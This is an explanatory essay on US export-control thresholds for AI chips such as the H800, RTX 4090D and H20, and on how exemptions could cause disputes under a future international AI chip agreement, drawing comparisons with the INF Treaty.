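Nvidia's next AI chip, the H100, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,824, more than three times the limit. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers. According to Nvidia's published specifications, it did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, but Nvidia cut the speed of its chip-to-chip link from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The standard connection to the rest of the computer adds 128, for a total of 528. The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so the H800 needed no licence.

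The H800's slower link might delay a job only slightly. Suppose each chip calculates for half a second and then sends 20 gigabytes of results to a neighbour. The quoted link speeds count both directions, so an H100 sends at 450 gigabytes a second and takes 0.04 seconds, while an H800 sends at 200 and takes 0.10. The whole step takes about 10 per cent longer on the H800. Engineers can avoid some of that delay by sending results while the chip is still calculating, but a job that exchanges more data would slow down more.

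The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software written to make the most of the chips' slower links. V3 was close to the best models of its time, so the limit on link speed had not achieved the bureau's aim.

Nvidia correctly said that the H800 complied with the rules. It had said that customers could not program the A800, a similar version of the A100, to exceed the limit. That statement addressed the part of the rule about what a chip could be programmed to do, much as American officials told Russia that the launchers in Romania lacked the software for Tomahawks. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to the controls as a whole, calling them an abuse meant to preserve American dominance in technology.

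US officials responded to Nvidia's H800 by changing the rule and did not accuse the company of breaking it. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) quotes them as saying the change was partly to "close loopholes". In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still let China do advanced AI work, she would control it the next day.

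### Processing performance and density

The revised rule of October 2023 dropped connection speed as a criterion in category 3A090 and relied on two other measures, one of which was the old score, renamed total processing performance. The bureau specified that a chip's operations should be counted the way its maker's data sheet usually counts them, so that a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations.

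The other measure was performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon made with modern manufacturing methods. Without this measure, a company could have sold small chips that each fell below the processing limit but matched a banned chip's performance density. A buyer could then have combined several of them to do the banned chip's work.

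The bureau also divided chips by their intended market. For exports to China, the October 2023 rule worked roughly as follows.

| Performance of the chip | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance of 4,800 or more | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Advance notice to the bureau |
| From 1,600 up to 4,800, with a density of 5.92 or more | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Outside the category |
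| From 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or from 1,600 up to 2,400 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau | Outside the category |
| Anything lower | Outside the category | Outside the category |

"Advance notice" refers to a new licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter with a written order tells the bureau what it wants to ship to China, and the bureau and other agencies have 25 days to object. If nobody objects, the exporter receives a confirmation number and may ship, though not to a military user or for a military use. Mondaq calls this a "grey zone", because the government kept the right to block shipments of chips that it had not plainly banned.

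### Gaming cards and the word "marketed"

After the bureau dropped the condition on connections, processing performance alone could not separate gaming cards from AI chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying the number of trillions by 16 bits gives a processing performance of about 5,285. The card was exempt under the 2022 rule because its only outside connection runs at 64 gigabytes a second, but it was over the 4,800 limit under the 2023 rule.

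The 4090 was exempt from the licence requirement as a chip "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", but it was still subject to advance notice. Nvidia stopped offering it in China and introduced the RTX 4090D there in December 2023. The new card had 14,592 processing cores, compared with the 4090's 16,384, and the same top speed, so its score was about 4,707 (5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384).

That put the 4090D about 2 per cent below the limit. Nvidia said that it had consulted the US government while developing the card, that the card was about 5 per cent slower than the 4090 in demanding games, and that owners could overclock it as they could its other gaming cards. Overclocking means running a chip faster than the speed its maker set. An owner who raised the 4090D's speed by a little over 2 per cent would take it past 4,800, so the card was below the limit only at the speed at which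 it was sold. The INF Treaty's "standard design mode" for cruise missiles raised a similar difficulty.

The 4090D's exemption also depended heavily on its intended market. Its silicon measures about 609 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 7.7, well above the 5.92 threshold. If Nvidia had put the same chip on a board designed and marketed for data centres, it would have needed a licence to export it to China.

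"Designed" and "marketed" can be judged from evidence such as a card's shape and cooling, its advertising, and its terms of sale. Nvidia's software licence for gaming cards has long forbidden most uses in data centres, which supports its account of its intended market. None of this prevents buyers from converting the cards, and hardware news sites reported in late 2023 that Chinese workshops were moving 4090 chips onto boards with coolers better suited to servers. The bureau's wording concerns what the designer and seller intended, so such a conversion would not by itself show that Nvidia had described the card falsely.

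Chinese officials objected to the October 2023 rules as a whole and said little about gaming cards. The bureau did not exempt every consumer product. According to Money.ro's *Washingtonul a revizuit regulile menite să îngreuneze accesul Chinei la cipuri*, a 2024 revision made clear that the controls also covered laptops containing controlled chips.

### The H20 and memory speed

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese data centres after the 2023 rule, so it could not rely on the exemption for chips meant for other markets. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of 2,368. This is just below 2,400, the score at which a chip of its density needed advance notice. If its silicon is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 at which a chip with its score would have needed notice.

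A customer would need nearly seven H20s to do arithmetic as fast as one H100. But the H20 has more memory than the standard H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350). If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, and a chip reads all 70 gigabytes to produce each piece of a word, the H20 can produce at most 57 pieces a second and the H100 at most 48.

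This example favors the H20 because it assumes a chip serves one user at a time. A chip that serves many users at once can read the weights once for all of them, so the H100's faster arithmetic matters again. Long questions also require a lot of arithmetic before the answer begins. Still, the H20 was much better at inference than its score under the export rules suggested. Inference also took a growing share of the work as reasoning models produced longer answers.

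American policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the chip, or any other chip that matched its memory or connection speeds. Nvidia said officials had cited the risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer. The published limits, which exempted the H20, had not changed. The bureau imposed the requirement by letter, using its power to notify a company that a product needs a licence.

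In July Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, now described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He was comparing it with what American customers could buy, whereas officials in April had looked at what it could do in a large installation, and both descriptions were accurate.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited calls by American legislators for chips that report their location, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches". The regulator has published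 no technical evidence that the H20 had either.

The proposals in Congress to add such a feature gave the regulator some reason to ask, but they were not evidence that Nvidia had already built one in. China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. It wanted to know whether the H20, which the United States had allowed through, contained something that Nvidia had not disclosed, whereas the American government was asking whether the chip fell on the right side of a performance limit.

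### What is in force in late 2026

The categories in 3A090 remain the basis of the American controls, but the bureau has added other conditions. In December 2024 it added category 3A090.c to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The category covers memory sold separately, so it does not apply to the H20, whose memory is packaged with the processor.

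Since 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered licences for some powerful chips bound for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this change to Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, up to a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has about the same processing score as the H100 and reads its memory at 4,800 gigabytes a second. The bureau had applied a measure of memory speed to the H20 only by letter, and this revision put that measure into a published rule.

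To get one of these licences, an exporter must ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register. An independent American laboratory must also confirm the chips' performance. JD Supra adds that the laboratory may test a sample from each batch but must not be under Chinese control. A laboratory can settle a dispute about processing or memory speed fairly easily, but it could not settle one about which market a company designed a chip for.

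The bureau has reversed the burden of proof for chips that come straight from a factory. A final rule in the Federal Register (2026) describes a presumption that certain advanced chips exported by manufacturing and packaging companies belong in category 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled group. The exporter can rebut this presumption, for example if the bureau has approved the chip's designer. The INF Treaty's type rules did not go as far, because the accuser still had to prove one case.

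The largest recent change took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 758 H100 chips, each rated at 15,824 units. Before the change, Chinese companies had been renting controlled chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimated that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

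National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply after delivery. If a foreign data centre with chips already installed starts renting that much computing to a Chinese company, its operator needs authorisation. Nobody could detect this change in the chips' legal status by inspecting the hardware. Capacity in linked data centres is counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings.

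### Exemptions for a purpose and exemptions for a small amount

The November rule exempts computing that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or videos to a website's users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires a system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and says the exemption also requires an online report to the bureau. The word "exclusively" resembles "solely" in the INF Treaty's exemption for interceptors. A company that also used the system to train a chatbot overnight would lose the exemption, but an outsider who saw only the building and its electricity supply would probably not notice the training.

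The US government had planned a different kind of exemption for research. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for most of the world but exempted small orders. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) gave universities and research organisations as examples of buyers that would benefit. The exemption covered up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. The buyer did not have to do research, so a bank in an eligible country could also have used it. The government would have had to count chips instead of judging whether a project was scientific.

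The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally ended it and, according to Holland & Knight, also removed the exception for small orders.

The American rules have no general exemption for inference, so a chip over the limits needs a licence even if the buyer promises to use it only to run finished models. But the purpose of a company's work can still count against it. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may put a foreign company on its trade blacklist for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if those models could support weapons of mass destruction, even if nobody has broken an export rule.

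### One government's reading of its own rule

The November rule also shows how a single government can settle what its words mean. Since 2023 the bureau had required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country. Some exporters apparently thought "entity" meant a company that received the chips. Wise (2026) reports in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* that the bureau issued guidance on 31 May 2026 on the scope of this requirement.

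In November the bureau went further, writing that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that received or used the chips themselves. It said the control also covered cases in which a Chinese company paid for the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. Holland & Knight note that the bureau advised companies that had breached the requirement to report themselves.

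Exporters can complain about such a reading, comment on the rule or challenge it in an American court, but they have to take it seriously because the bureau issues the licences and starts penalty proceedings. China has no part in deciding what the rule means. It can call the controls unfair or retaliate, but it cannot say that the United States broke a promise to China by reading "for an entity" broadly. When the State Department said that "missile" in the INF Treaty meant a one-way system, Russia had an equal right to read the word differently. Members of an agreement on AI chips would have the same right to dispute each other's readings of its terms.

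### A draft agreement between governments

The most detailed published draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to study and revise.

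The draft's definition of "AI chips" includes chips designed mainly for AI and may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it. A gaming card could therefore count as an AI chip whatever its maker intended. Scher and colleagues say no clear line separates AI chips from others, and they regulate the total capacity of a group of chips rather than the type of chip.

The proposal measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, using total processing performance, the same metric as the American export rules. A "covered chip cluster" is a group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which means a total processing performance above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count together if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second between machines, or work together over a network. Each government would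 have to place all such clusters in declared facilities open to inspectors.

The products that Nvidia built around the American limits would reach this threshold in different ways.

| Chip | Number that exceeds the processing limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H800 | 17 | 17 |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 4090D | 54 | 54 |
| H20 | 107 | 14 |

Since either limit is enough, 14 H20s would make a covered cluster, compared with 17 H100s, even though the H20 fell below the American processing limits. Scher and colleagues included memory to prevent people from spreading a training run across many small groups of chips.

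### Consumers, research and inference in the draft

The draft does not exempt consumer chips as a category, but few consumers own enough hardware to be covered. Scher and colleagues point out that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that nobody would cross the threshold with a few old games consoles. The cost argument is weaker for gaming cards, since 48 RTX 4090s cost about $77,000 at their US launch price. An internet café or animation studio with that many in one building would have a covered cluster if the cards counted as AI chips. The draft leaves the exact definition to an annex that negotiators would write later.

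Smaller groups of chips could stay outside the declared facilities, provided that nobody networked them into a larger cluster, moved them to evade monitoring or used them for forbidden training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents are probably easy enough to find, but those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The threshold of 16 is in the range they expect to be hardest to detect.

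They chose 16 to match the draft's limits on training. A training run of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and one of more than 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. With 16 H100s at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, a run would reach the lower limit in 7.3 days and the upper one in about two years. Someone with a small, unmonitored group of chips could therefore carry out a medium-sized run in secret but would have to wait much longer to complete an illegal one. DeepSeek's V3, trained on H800s, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and would have been illegal under the draft.

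The draft permits research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, but it would not exempt scientists' chips. The coalition's technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, including safety tests and self-driving vehicles. The draft would restrict other research that made general AI systems more capable, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. Training a model for drug discovery might also improve general training methods, so officials would have to decide whether the work was permitted or restricted.

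Inference on existing models could continue, but large clusters would remain under inspection. To distinguish inference from training, inspectors could monitor the chips' power use and network traffic, rerun some of the declared work, or limit the speed of the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues write that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference, so chips joined by slow cables could run a model but not train one effectively. The 2022 American rule relied on a similar idea. DeepSeek's work with Nvidia's H800 shows that engineers can adapt to slower connections, although the H800's were still far faster than those considered in the draft.

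Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, a model produces many attempts at a task, and its weights are then adjusted according to which attempts succeeded. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing time. Under the draft, reinforcement learning counts as training, but an inspector might see long periods of ordinary inference before the weights changed. Scher and colleagues also say it is unclear how hard it would be to check that an existing model was not doing forbidden research, which would also be inference.

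The draft agreement allows for devices, built into chips or added later, that would let the coalition's governing council disable the chips if it could not verify compliance. The Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of hiding something similar in the H20. Under the agreement, China would know about the device and share control of it, but Chinese officials would first have to be satisfied that the United States had no separate means of access.

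To avoid arguments about purpose, the draft assumes that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove what the developer intended. It also lets the technical body's director change some limits immediately, for 30 days, if delay would be dangerous. The change would then lapse unless the governing council, at first only the United States and China, agreed to keep it. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. A separate process would handle disputes, but if the two countries disagreed about whether a room full of gaming cards contained "AI chips", neither could change the definition without the other.

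## How exempt AI hardware could lead to similar accusations

No treaty on AI chips exists yet, so any prediction about disputes under one is conjecture. Disputes under the INF Treaty suggest three ways AI hardware could cause them. The INF Treaty's exemption for target missiles depended on the purpose of each launch. Its definition of a cruise missile was later applied to armed drones, which its drafters had probably not considered. At Aegis Ashore, a legal launcher and an illegal one could differ only in how their owner had equipped them.

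### Disagreement without cheating

In *On Compliance*, the international lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom break treaties out of calculated self-interest. They think an apparent breach more often comes from unclear wording, a government's inability to do what it promised, or the time that compliance takes. Unclear wording creates a "zone of ambiguity" in which nobody can say precisely what is allowed. Drafters fail to foresee some situations, and when they can't agree on how to treat others, they settle on a phrase that each side can read in its own way.

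Adding detail to a treaty doesn't prevent these disputes. Chayes and Chayes point out that a detailed list implies that anything not on it is allowed, and that precise rules create loopholes, as in the American tax code. The INF exemption for boosters had several exact conditions, and the parties still disagreed over the word "objects". The American chip export rules set exact numerical limits, and Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them.

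A court can decide what a country's law means, but a state acting in good faith can usually keep to its own reading of a treaty and try to persuade the other governments. Chayes and Chayes thought almost all the American charges of Soviet cheating on arms control were open to this kind of dispute. The exception was the charge about a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

Their theory fits the INF disputes over target missiles and drones well, but not the dispute over the 9M729. If American intelligence was right, Russia arranged its test flights to hide a banned missile. An exempt category makes it harder to tell honest disagreement from cheating, because a cheating government can make the same arguments as an honest one.

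### Research clusters and the problem of purpose

An agreement could limit large groups of AI chips but exempt any group that its owner used only for research. Exempt and restricted chips would then differ only in how they were used.

An exemption for AI hardware would be harder to check than the INF Treaty's exemption for boosters. Russia could watch a Hera launch, and it and the United States agreed on roughly what had flown. A data centre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are computing, so an accuser might dispute both what the owner did and whether the exemption allowed it.

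The word "only" would also cause disputes. A laboratory might train a powerful model for safety research, to study whether it deceives its users, but the laboratory would then have a powerful model. Similarly, the United States launched Hera to test its defences, but each launch also gave it experience with a missile whose range was banned.

Computers are easier to check than rockets in one respect, because inspectors can repeat a computation. The owner saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data. An inspector picks one interval, repeats that part of the training on a trusted machine and compares the result with the next saved copy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared work.

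Rerunning can show what the chips computed, but not why. Drafters could avoid some arguments by basing the exemption on facts that a rerun can establish, such as the number of operations in a training run or the kind of data it used. An exemption for training runs on protein structures, for example, would be easier to apply than one for "medical research". But scientists whose work didn't fit the description would lose the exemption, however harmless their purpose.

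### Inference chips that help with training

An exemption for inference chips would be hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The chips that generate these attempts don't change the model's weights, but training can't proceed without their output.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and includes reinforcement learning. The definition could be read broadly, to cover generating the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning, or narrowly, to cover only adjusting the weights. The broad reading is better, since the draft names reinforcement learning as a whole. The choice matters less in this draft than it might elsewhere, because inspectors would monitor all large groups of AI chips. But if an agreement exempted inference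 chips, the choice could decide whether a country that used them to generate attempts had broken it.

By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight to write each word or piece of a word, and about six to learn from it. Writing therefore takes a quarter of all the operations if the developer trains on every attempt, but four-fifths if it trains only on the best of every twelve. In the second case, most of the operations would fall outside the training limit under the narrow reading.

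A developer could put its exempt chips in a different city or country from its training chips. The attempts are text, which takes up little space. The training site has to send back the adjusted model, but a model with 100 billion one-byte weights would take about 13 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The INF Treaty's definition of a cruise missile had caused no trouble with the weapons of 1987, but the armed Predator exposed a similar gap in it. A rule written in 2020 could have separated training chips from inference chips fairly easily, since developers then trained language models mainly on text written by people. Separating them became much harder once developers began to train models heavily on the models' own attempts at tasks.

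A definition can also remain clear while advances in technology make it less useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, 16 H100s could do what about 3,900 could do at the start. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

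An exemption for small clusters or gaming cards might therefore be harmless when governments signed it but dangerous a few years later, even if no owner had changed anything. The INF Treaty's limits did not have this problem because they were set by missile range, and 500 kilometres was the same distance in 2019 as in 1987. Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on AI research partly for this reason. They warn that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could, or should, monitor them.

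### Chips that differ only in their settings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists two ways to limit a chip to inference. A manufacturer could design it only for inference, and companies such as Groq and Amazon already make chips that specialise in inference. Or someone could restrict an ordinary AI chip after manufacture by changing its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. This second method would also require better security on the chip and probably a licence that the chip needs to run.

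A chip restricted by firmware resembles an Aegis Ashore launcher, which the United States said lacked the software and equipment to launch Tomahawks. The same legal question would arise, because a government could call it a training chip on the grounds that it was physically able to train, that its owner intended to use it for training, or that it had already been used for training.

Restoring the chip's abilities would probably be easier than bringing missiles and crews to Romania unnoticed. Someone who could unlock the firmware might convert thousands of chips over a network in a day, and restore the restriction before an inspector arrived. Scher and colleagues add that owners could refuse to install firmware updates that restricted their chips.

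A suitably designed chip can send a report of the firmware it is running, signed with a secret key stored inside it, and a distant inspector can check the signature. This is called attestation. Russia had no similar way to check the launch cells in Romania. However, the inspector has to trust whoever made the chip and its key. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about hidden access to the H20, so they might not believe a report from an American chip, or might suspect that it contained more than the firmware version.

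The United States once relied on technical limits that the Soviet Union might not have been able to see. In the 1980s Congress required the Reagan administration to keep its tests of space-based missile defences within the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned tests of "components". According to Chayes and Chayes, a special Pentagon unit reviewed each test to make sure the device couldn't work as a component, usually because it had too little power or some other built-in limit. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret and outsiders couldn't necessarily observe the limits. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

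### An invented dispute

In this invented case, Country A and Country B have agreed to ban training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations and put their training chips under inspection. They exempt "inference accelerators", which they define as chips whose firmware prevents them from changing a model's weights. Country A declares 20,000 exempt accelerators at one site. Each is half as fast as an H100, so together they have the speed of 10,000 H100s.

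An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the site runs at 40 per cent of its top speed for 90 days, it performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

That would have been a frontier-scale training run in 2023. Outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, are about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The earlier figure is a high estimate for chips generating text, which often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

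Country A's leading AI company releases a model that is much better at mathematics than its last one. Country B's satellites have recorded steady heat from the exempt site day and night for three months, whereas a service for the public would probably produce less heat at night. Country B also has an informant at the company, who says that the exempt chips generated millions of attempts at mathematical problems. Country B accuses Country A of an illegal training run.

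Country A denies this, saying that the accelerators never changed a weight and that their firmware made doing so impossible. A separate, inspected cluster adjusted the weights using 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. Country B adds the work of the exempt site and gets 3.9 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the limit. Even if the exempt chips ran at only 10 per cent of their top speed, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵. Both governments may have their facts right but disagree about which operations count towards the limit.

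Country A then accuses Country B of using an exempt climate research cluster to train a general-purpose model. Country A may have suspected this for a year but kept quiet to protect the exemption for its own chips. The timing makes the accusation look like a diversion, as it did when Russia revived its complaint about target missiles in July 2014, but the accusation could still be true.

Each government could offer evidence, but most of it would reveal something valuable.

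| Possible step | What it could show | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Country A lets inspectors check the firmware on a random sample of accelerators | Whether those chips could change weights on that day | Weaknesses in the chips' security |
| Country A reruns parts of the exempt site's work | Whether the chips were answering customers or attempting practice problems | The model's weights and customers' conversations |
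| Country A opens the records of its inspected cluster | Where the training text came from | The company's training methods |
| Country B publishes its satellite readings | That the site ran at a steady load | How well its satellites work |
| Country B publishes its informant's documents | What the company had planned | Who the informant is |
| Country B reruns parts of the climate cluster's work | Whether the cluster trained a general-purpose model | Unpublished research and software |

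Country A would probably offer the firmware check first, because it reveals the least. But that check would also do the least to resolve the dispute, since Country B's charge doesn't depend on whether the accelerators have changed any weights. Russia's display of a missile canister in 2019 had a similar weakness.

The records of the inspected cluster would be more useful. They resemble telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test. According to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russia denied in December 2017 that telemetry from the 9M729's flights supported the American charge. The two governments in the invented case could at least rerun part of the work to check the records. To protect the model, they could do this on a machine inside Country A that reported only whether the results matched. Country A would have to be sure that the machine didn't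 copy its secrets, and Country B would have to be sure that nobody had rigged it.

If all this succeeded, Country B would learn that the exempt chips had generated the attempts and that the other cluster had adjusted the weights. The two governments would still disagree about whether generating the attempts was part of the training run. As in the Hera dispute, they would need to agree on what the text means.

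### Objections to the comparison

AI chips are far more numerous than the 2,692 missiles that the two countries destroyed under the INF Treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it identified house only about 15 per cent of the total. The 20,000 accelerators in the invented case would be about a thousandth of the world's stock.

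A type rule like the INF Treaty's would therefore work badly. A single forbidden training run would legally reclassify every chip of the model used as a training chip, including chips in banks and hospitals in countries uninvolved in the dispute. Negotiators would probably apply the rule to clusters instead. An accuser would then have to prove its case for each cluster, the kind of burden the INF drafters used the type rule to avoid.

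Most AI chips also belong to companies, whereas the disputed missiles and launchers belonged to governments. A company could break an agreement without its government's knowledge. Chayes and Chayes give the example of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which bought equipment from American and West German suppliers even though both governments presumably wanted to stop such sales. Country A's government might therefore be wrongly blamed for a violation that a company did commit at the data centre.

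Companies also replace their chips quickly. The Hera dispute lasted about twenty years, and a data centre might replace its chips four or five times in that period. Complaints about an old chip might lapse when its owner scrapped it, but each new chip could raise a new question about how to classify it, and a slow commission might never catch up.

Some negotiators might conclude that firmware limits are too easy to reverse and refuse to base an exemption on them. That would be sensible and would prevent disputes about settings, but there could still be disputes about purpose, or about inference chips that can't train but help with training.

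A more basic objection is that rival governments will accuse each other however a treaty is worded. Russia opposed American missile defences in Europe before the plans included any Mk-41 launchers, and better wording would not have changed its mind. But the wording did affect what Russia could call a breach. American ships carried far more Tomahawks than the Romanian site could have held, but Russia did not include those ships in its treaty complaints because the treaty plainly allowed them. A government can still look for grievances under clear rules, but it will find fewer plausible ones.

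Governments may also never make such a treaty. Arms control is easier if outsiders can tell a banned item from a permitted one, or if inspectors can look closely without learning much else. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can resemble one that makes material for bombs, but nuclear plants are separate from most other military and commercial activity, so governments have accepted inspections.

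Talks on anti-satellite weapons had neither advantage. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also damage one. The Americans refused, but they couldn't find a good way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of space systems could reveal too much.

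AI chips seem closer to the satellites than to the uranium plants. The same chip can serve civilian and military users, and an inspector might learn a lot about unrelated work. But chips are easier to control in one respect, because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Governments could therefore count new chips at the factory much more easily than check how owners later used them. That favours an agreement based on quantities over one that exempts chips according to their use.

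### Definitions that expire

The INF Treaty did not provide for regular updates to its definitions. Its exemption for boosters set no date by which a stage had to exist to qualify, and a formal protocol on drones would probably have needed approval from the US Senate. Chayes and Chayes describe treaties that can be updated faster. Some put technical matters in an annex that the parties can change by vote. The International Civil Aviation Organization can make safety and operating rules that bind its members, though treaties that grant such powers often let members opt out.

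An AI agreement could have each exemption lapse after a set period, perhaps two years, unless the parties renewed it. At the rate of improvement cited above, developers could by then train a given model with a ninth of the operations needed at the start. In the invented dispute, a renewal review before Country A relied on the exemption might have forced the two countries to decide whether writing attempts counted as training.

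Companies take years to design chips and build data centres, so if the exemption had an end date, they would risk investing in hardware that later became illegal. An end date also gives bargaining power to the government that dislikes the exemption, which can refuse to renew it, whereas without one the government that benefits can refuse any change. American senators might object if officials could change the treaty's scope every two years without Senate approval.

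### Differences that outsiders can check

The dispute over Aegis Ashore might have been easier to settle if the launchers had been built with a functionally related observable difference, a visible feature that made them unable to fire Tomahawks. A manufacturer could build a similar difference into inference chips by leaving out the fast connections that large training runs need. Inspectors could open a few randomly chosen chips or test them in a laboratory. Omitting the connections would be more reliable than restricting them in firmware, because the owner couldn't add the missing circuits later.

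The manufacturer would have to make a separate product, and buyers would get less for their money. Large models often run on several connected chips, so slow connections would also slow some ordinary inference. Attestation would cost less, but only if both governments trusted the keys.

Neither method would have resolved the hypothetical dispute, because a chip that can't change a model's weights can still generate the attempts used to train a model on another chip. The definition in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would work better. It describes an AI chip as one that efficiently performs operations for AI "development or deployment", which includes inference, so Country A's accelerators would have counted as AI chips whatever their firmware did. But an agreement based on this definition would cover much more commercial hardware, and governments could still argue about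 whether a gaming card was efficient enough to qualify.

### Inspections and the canister rule

The INF Treaty did not let inspectors into the research sites that launched boosters. An AI agreement could instead let an owner keep an exemption only while it admits inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any site with enough computing power to break an agreement must be under control. By that standard, Country A's site should never have been free from inspection, though it might have qualified for less frequent visits than a training site.

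Inspectors could check a random sample of the site's work. If the site kept complete records and a tenth of its work was forbidden, rerunning 30 randomly chosen parts would give inspectors about a 96 per cent chance of finding some of it. The method fails if the owner can leave work out of the records, so the chips or the network would need a tamper-resistant way to log it. Inspections would also risk exposing models and customers' data. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the cost of enforcement to rise as smaller amounts of computing become enough to break an agreement.

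The INF Treaty itself contained another way to deal with equipment that outsiders couldn't see into. Under Article VII, paragraph 10(b), in the text published by the Arms Control Association, a launch canister of the type used for an intermediate-range ballistic missile counted as a complete missile unless its owner proved "to the satisfaction of the other Party" that it contained no such missile. Inspectors therefore didn't have to prove what was in a closed canister.

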